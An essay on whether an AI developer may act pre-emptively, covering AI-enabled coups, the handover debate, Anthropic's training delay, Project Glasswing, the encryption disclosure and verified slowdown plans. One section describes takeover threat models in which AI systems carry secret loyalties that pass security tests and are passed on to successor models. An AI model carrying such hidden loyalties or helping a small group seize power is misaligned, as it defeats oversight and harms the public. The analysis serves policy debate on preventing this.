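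The usual reply to the objection from consent is that people killed by a catastrophe did not consent either. A careless developer imposes its risk on everyone, and anyone who holds back out of respect for consent lets that developer decide for the whole world. This is a good reply, because doing nothing isn't neutral and the careless competitors have little basis for complaining that they weren't consulted.

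But the reply doesn't show that this particular company may act. Suppose the 10% risk that remains after the shutdown comes from the company's own AI, which might be misaligned. Nobody agreed to that risk either, so the argument against the competitors also applies to the company, though the risk is smaller. The reply also justifies only ending the danger, not governing people afterward.

The company might answer that people would have agreed if they had known what it knew, and that they will agree later. Locke says that prerogative partly consists in the people "acquiescing" in what a ruler has already done. But acquiescence is evidence of approval only when people could have objected. If nobody can resist the company, those who approve and those who have given up will behave much the same way.

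### How a small group could take power

Locke's last remedy, resistance, used to work partly because rulers needed many people to obey them. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this protection and let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy.

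A head of government or a military leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader. No person would then be in a position to refuse an illegal order.

The people who run an AI project could also train secret loyalties into its systems. A military robot, for example, might pass every security test, enter service with the army and later take part in a coup. If AI systems help build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.

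A small group could also keep the most capable AI for itself. With superhuman help in designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers, the group could increase its power step by step until it could take over. A group inside the government or a few senior people inside a company could do this.

The company in the opening example already has much of what this last route requires. An AI that can repeatedly break into well-defended data centres could probably also break into a parliament's email or an army's communications. The company's executives might never consider using it this way, but preparing to protect the world would involve much of the same work as preparing to rule it.

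Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI projects adopt and enforce rules against such misuse, let auditors look for secret loyalties, and share access to their strongest systems among several independent groups. A developer that followed this advice could hardly carry out a pre-emptive strategy, because too many people would know what its AI could do and have access to it. This conflict is also a practical reason for Critch's view that no single company should have the power to shut down everyone else's AI.

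### What outsiders could observe

A developer that seized power to protect everyone might at first look exactly like one that seized it for its own benefit. In both cases, competitors' computers would stop working and the company would announce that it had prevented a catastrophe. The announcement would be very weak evidence of good intentions, because a company that wanted power for itself would make it too.

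Better evidence would come from actions that a self-serving group would be reluctant to take. Outsiders could check whether the company stopped training more powerful systems itself, or shut down its competitors and carried on. They could also check whether it made money from the shutdown, whether its executives appeared in court, and whether it gave control of the system to somebody who could use it against them. If auditors had access beforehand, they could check whether the AI obeyed one person or needed approval from several people who didn't answer to each other.

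To illustrate with invented figures, suppose outsiders initially think half of such groups are sincere. If 80% of sincere groups would give up control within 90 days, but only 20% of self-serving ones would, then a handover raises the chance that this group is sincere to 80%, and a refusal lowers it to 20%. But by the time outsiders had this evidence, a self-serving group would have had 90 days to make itself impossible to remove.

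A sincere group might also fail the test. It may believe it must keep its AI running to find hidden projects, and that any government would misuse the system if given control of it. Its behaviour would then be very hard to distinguish from a dictator's.

Even perfect knowledge of the group's motives would not settle whether it may act for everyone. Locke quotes a saying that the reigns of good princes have always been the most dangerous to their people's liberties. The people let a good ruler act outside the law, and a worse successor then claims the same freedom as a right. A chief executive who used the AI only to save the world would eventually retire, and the next one would inherit the AI along with a precedent for acting on everyone's behalf.

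### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

The successor might be an AI. A shutdown lasting decades would require monitoring the world's data centres and deciding which ones to disable, and an AI would probably do most of that work. In November 2026 AI leaders argued in public about how far people should let superintelligent AI make such decisions.

The argument began with an Axios report on 25 November, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, in which Mills (2026) wrote that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited Amodei's remark in February that people will want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta had written that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that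 he wanted people to keep agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. The company told Axios that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He said he opposes letting AI govern society but has mixed views on letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also said that using AI too autonomously to build its successors might need limits. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks.

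Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, calls the Axios framing uncharitable and finds the denial consistent with everything Amodei has said in public. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

Most of the remarks Mills quotes concern particular tasks, so they fit Amodei's distinction fairly well. The main exception is a passage in a 2024 essay about an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward. That sounds much more like government, though Amodei presented it as only one possibility. His denial also doesn't show what some of his employees believe.

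His rivals may have similar plans. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, says the AI industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force in society. Ball rejects this idea and told a Harvard audience that people share it because it seems inevitable (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Mowshowitz thinks no AI company has a workable way to build superintelligence and keep people in charge. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards before each increase (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). But if only the companies set those limits, they would still be deciding for everyone else.

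Amodei wrote in his reply that people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination "at the altar of efficiency or security". Taken literally, this rules out the attack in the opening example even if it would succeed, because the company would be giving up legitimacy for security. A consequentialist would find "never" far too strong when the alternative might be extinction.

### Karpf's objection

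A company head can greatly influence other people's future without attacking anyone. In September 2026, Amodei proposed ways for the whole field to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked why Amodei should be the one to set the pace.

Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but he objects that all the proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. He is especially doubtful about Amodei's plan to have outside evaluators work inside AI companies, which Amodei compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf points out that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without a similar requirement and the threat of fines, he expects the evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001.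 He thinks evaluators who work beside company staff earning five times as much will eventually apply for jobs there.

Karpf overstates when he says that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. Amodei's plan also calls for government regulation, and for the United States and other democracies to help AI companies coordinate (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Amodei had already said that a small group of AI leaders, including himself, should not be in charge of the technology's future (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*).

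The point about enforcement is much harder to answer, and it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says Anthropic can revoke any authority over it held by METR, one of the evaluators Amodei has in mind. Even if a chief executive sincerely invites outside evaluators in, only a law can stop a successor from removing them.

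## Acting alone without pre-empting others

A company that is ahead in AI can use its lead without attacking anybody. In 2026 Anthropic postponed training a model and let defenders use a dangerous model before attackers had anything like it. It and OpenAI also told the US government about a discovery before telling the public. In each case a company made the first decision by itself, but governments and competitors could still respond.

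### Anthropic's slowdown

Slowing capabilities progress is meant to give safety research time to catch up. In his September essay, Amodei argued that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time to work on alignment. He proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. AI companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and finally democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step because the other two require agreement from other parties.

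In November Anthropic went further and moved the start of pretraining for its next model from that month to January. Amodei said the company needed the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Its smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects this to recover some of the lost time, but far from all of it.

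Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but the effect is small because research continues during the delay. The forecasters expect a larger effect from Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capabilities research, if the company keeps to it throughout the period of rapid progress. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days.

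*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) calculates how waiting periods would affect when superintelligence arrives.

| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
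| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

Waiting has a limited effect because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In the 60-day case, each day of waiting after a new model delays superintelligence by about 2.1 days. If that ratio held, delaying superintelligence by a year would require waiting about 174 days after every new model. All these figures come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so an error in it could make them all wrong.

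Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, since a company that releases a product six weeks late may lose customers even if the delay hardly changes when AI becomes dangerous. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He thinks Amodei is offering to slow down to about 85 km/h when the driver needs to stop.

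Outsiders also find it hard to tell how much the company has given up. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Evaluators inside the company could probably settle this. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors don't seem to have expected much of a sacrifice. That makes the delay weak evidence that Anthropic would accept one that hurt it.

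But a company that slows down alone does face competitive pressure. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down by itself. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing the whole field. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had a similar objection to earlier temporary slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions.

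### The race to the top and the race with China

In his November essay, Amodei describes Anthropic's "race to the top" as setting an example that other companies copy because they compete with Anthropic for staff and customers. He denies that it is an attempt to finish a safe AI before somebody else finishes an unsafe one. When new employees say they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people do this.

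A race to the top is close to the opposite of a pre-emptive strategy, because it works only if competitors notice the example and respond. But Amodei admits that it works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is therefore racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and is encouraging others to do both. He thinks the benefit doesn't justify the racing, since a company in second place can also set an example.

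Some of Anthropic's defenders still describe its aim in the way that Amodei rejects. One reader of StanislavKrym's post says the company wants to develop AI safely before someone else does it unsafely. He argues that if things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds AI quickly, but only 60% when anyone else does, Anthropic shouldn't stop alone. This is the saviour premium again, and it assumes that somebody else will certainly carry on. If Anthropic's stopping might instead lead to a general halt in which nothing went wrong, stopping would be the better choice if the chance of such a halt was above 50%. The argument also fails if Anthropic has overestimated its own safety by 20 percentage points.

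Amodei makes a similar argument about countries. In the same essay, he opposes a complete pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Anthropic had said after the 2025 Paris AI summit that democracies must lead and that authoritarian countries must not use AI to establish global military dominance.

Amodei's approach keeps part of the first-mover argument. It assumes that a great deal depends on who builds powerful AI first, and that the first builder might gain enough power to dominate everyone else. But it doesn't include a pre-emptive attack. Amodei wants to hold China back with export controls on chips while seeking safety agreements with the Chinese government. Both policies are public and depend on the US government.

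It is less clear how being first would protect democracies once China had built similar systems. They might use their lead to strengthen their defences so that China's AI could not overpower them, which would not be pre-emptive. But if they used it to stop China from ever catching up, they would be doing as a group of states what the company in the opening example planned. Beijing can't easily know which they intend, so even democracies that wanted the lead only for defence would face the problem of reassuring foreign governments.

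Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long a slowdown would need to last. Amodei wrote that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and Lifland takes him to mean that a slowdown within the United States might be enough. Lifland expects alignment to need many years of slowdown. Amodei himself says American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so if Lifland is right, the United States would lose its lead long before it had solved alignment.

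### Mythos and the defenders' head start

Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic declined to release widely in April 2026, had found thousands of serious software flaws. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It promised them up to $100 million of free use. These organisations could find and repair flaws before attackers had a model capable of finding them. In June, Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many of its competitors would have similar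 models within 6–12 months.

Finding flaws was much quicker than fixing them. By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which often depend on volunteers. It had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed only 75, according to Anthropic's first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

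Anthropic expected to confirm nearly 3,900 serious flaws in these projects. Even if maintainers had made all 75 repairs in the six weeks after the launch, they would need more than six years to fix every flaw at that rate. The rate was likely to rise, since most maintainers were still within the 90 days that the industry usually allows before a flaw becomes public.

The number of fixes doesn't seem to have risen enough. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's records in September and found 26,153 findings of all severities from the company's own scans. Its public ledger listed 202 as fixed, while its dashboard listed 421. Garrity works for a company that sells information about software flaws, but he used Anthropic's own data. He also found that maintainers rated 51% of the flaws as serious, while Claude rated 92% of the same flaws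 as serious. So the backlog is probably less dangerous than it looks, though it's still very large.

Organisations with plenty of staff did better. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos. The head start therefore helped large software companies much more than the volunteers whose code many of them rely on.

Some people whose job was to defend others didn't get access at first. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps American banks and power plants protect themselves, did not have the model. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American ones, did have it. CISA got full access only in June, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

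European agencies and banks also had to wait for access. Of eight national cybersecurity agencies that Politico contacted, only Germany's was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model, according to Shopifreaks' *European regulators were largely left out of Anthropic's Mythos rollout* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested it. Large American banks got access before European ones, which were still waiting in mid-May (Payment Expert, *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out*, 2026). In June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries.

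Any list of trusted defenders will leave out people who need protection, and a longer list makes a leak more likely. Just Security noted reports in April that unauthorised users had already gained access to Mythos. The programme can also look threatening from abroad, and a Chinese official could reasonably see it as giving a weapon to one side. Defense One points out that military and intelligence hackers can use such models to speed up their attacks, and Anthropic said Mythos was another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI.

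Critics also had to take much of the programme on trust. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, doubted that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem. Anthropic said that publishing them before the flaws were repaired would help attackers. That is a good reason to keep the details of a flaw secret, but it doesn't explain why the company's own counts of repairs are inconsistent.

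Governments could still respond to the programme. In June the US government used export controls to suspend access to two later models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. That suspension didn't last either, as Anthropic was selling newer versions of both to the public in November.

### Telling the government about broken encryption

Anthropic and OpenAI decided to report the encryption weaknesses to the US government first. Security researchers who find a flaw in a program similarly tell the people who can repair it and wait before publishing, so that attackers don't learn about the flaw while everyone is still vulnerable.

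Replacing an encryption method takes much longer than repairing a program, because every organisation that uses it has to change its systems. Anthropic and OpenAI, which found the weaknesses, had expected to finish moving to newer standards several years from now, but have brought the date forward to the first half of 2027. Even they need months, so a hospital with an old computer system may need years, which would give attackers more time to find the same weaknesses.

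Others may well find the weaknesses, since they lie in the underlying mathematics and two companies discovered them separately. A third company, possibly in another country, could do the same with a strong enough model. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged this when they said that American laboratories "are not the only research labs".

Secrecy also left the public confused. By the last weekend of November, rumours were spreading in the industry that Anthropic had learned to defeat encryption, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, but the same day it joined two other federal bodies in saying there was no immediate and widespread threat. The companies published a statement three days later but did not name the affected methods. The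 Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that bitcoin owners, for example, still don't know whether the mathematics behind its signatures is affected, and warns that knowledge of where encryption fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult.

The officials have mixed interests, because the NSA wants American systems to be secure but also benefits if it can read foreign messages. Telling one government about the weaknesses therefore gives it an advantage over all the others. In this case the agency publicly urged people to switch to the newer standards, which would eventually remove most of that advantage. A government that wanted to exploit the weaknesses for as long as possible would not have given that advice.

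### Giving up a lead or spending it

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

A promise by its closest competitor to help the leader could reduce the pressure to cut corners. In the race model described earlier, teams take more risks when they hate the thought of losing, and a leader who knows its competitor will help has less reason to hurry. The promise works only if the leader knows about it in advance, so it can't depend on surprise.

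But OpenAI would decide whether the other project was safe enough and close enough for the promise to apply, and a company that thinks it is the most careful will rarely find that a competitor qualifies. In late 2026, company leaders were openly discussing AGI, yet OpenAI and Google were still frequently updating the models that competed with Anthropic's. Keeping the promise could also create a different danger, because two leading laboratories working together would be further ahead of everyone else than either was alone, and fewer outsiders would be able to notice their mistakes.

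A leading company could also use its lead to work on safety while remaining independent. Under the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, Anthropic should delay development as needed if it has a lead, until it either has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe or no longer has a lead.

A company that is nine months ahead could spend six months on alignment and still be three months ahead. But if its lead is really only four months, competitors will overtake it before the work is finished. Copying and theft would shorten the lead further. A company also has to gain a lead before it can use it, so this plan can justify racing now in return for a promise to be careful later. Such a promise is more believable if the company has already given up part of its lead when doing so was a real sacrifice.

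### A verified international slowdown

Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four colleagues at the AI Futures Project recommend that everyone slow down together. In *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), they imagine that the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify. Companies in several countries then develop AI gradually and share "everything but the model weights", as Kokotajlo put it in Axios' *First look*, so that outsiders can check their work. In the scenario, the agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

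Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he doesn't want a careful company to race ahead. Even if its AI obeyed it perfectly, he said, its chief executive might be able to take over the country, and China and Russia would have good reason to fear an attack. He therefore calls rapid AI self-improvement a power grab as well as a safety risk.

The table applies the four marks of a pre-emptive strategy to this proposal and the other plans.

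| Plan | One decider | Vanishing benefit | Costly reversal | Safety as the reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training delay | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Restricted release of Mythos | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Reporting the encryption flaws | At first | Partly | Yes, officials can't forget them | Yes |
| OpenAI's promise to assist | Yes | No | Only after a merger | Yes |
| Spending a lead on safety | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
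| Verified slowdown | No | No | No | Yes |

The plans marked "partly" lose some of their value if others catch up too soon. Defenders lose their head start once attackers get a model like Mythos, and a careful company can no longer set the pace if competitors overtake it. But none of these plans requires stopping other people from objecting, and most work better if others respond by repairing their software or slowing down too.

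The verified slowdown is the only plan in the table that no single actor can carry out. It could gain ten years, compared with a few days or weeks for Anthropic's voluntary measures, but the ten years come from a scenario that assumes governments do what Kokotajlo and his colleagues recommend, whereas Anthropic has already postponed a training run. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause", arguing that China wouldn't (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

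Sharing nearly everything would also help a country that left the agreement and raced, because it would already know the others' methods and lack only their weights. The agreement would need monitoring that could detect this quickly enough for the others to react.

Kokotajlo has since said he may regret that little important happens in the scenario until the two countries make a deal. He now thinks serious regulation at home should come first, partly because it would make a deal with China more likely. A company that slows down alone could also make a deal more likely by showing that a slowdown is possible, but only if people in Beijing can see that it has happened.

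If China refused any deal, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China, while trying to slow China down. This fallback applies the idea of spending a lead to a country instead of a developer. Whether it would be pre-emptive depends on how the United States tried to slow China. Export controls leave Beijing free to negotiate or make its own chips, but secret sabotage would be much closer to the plan in the opening example.
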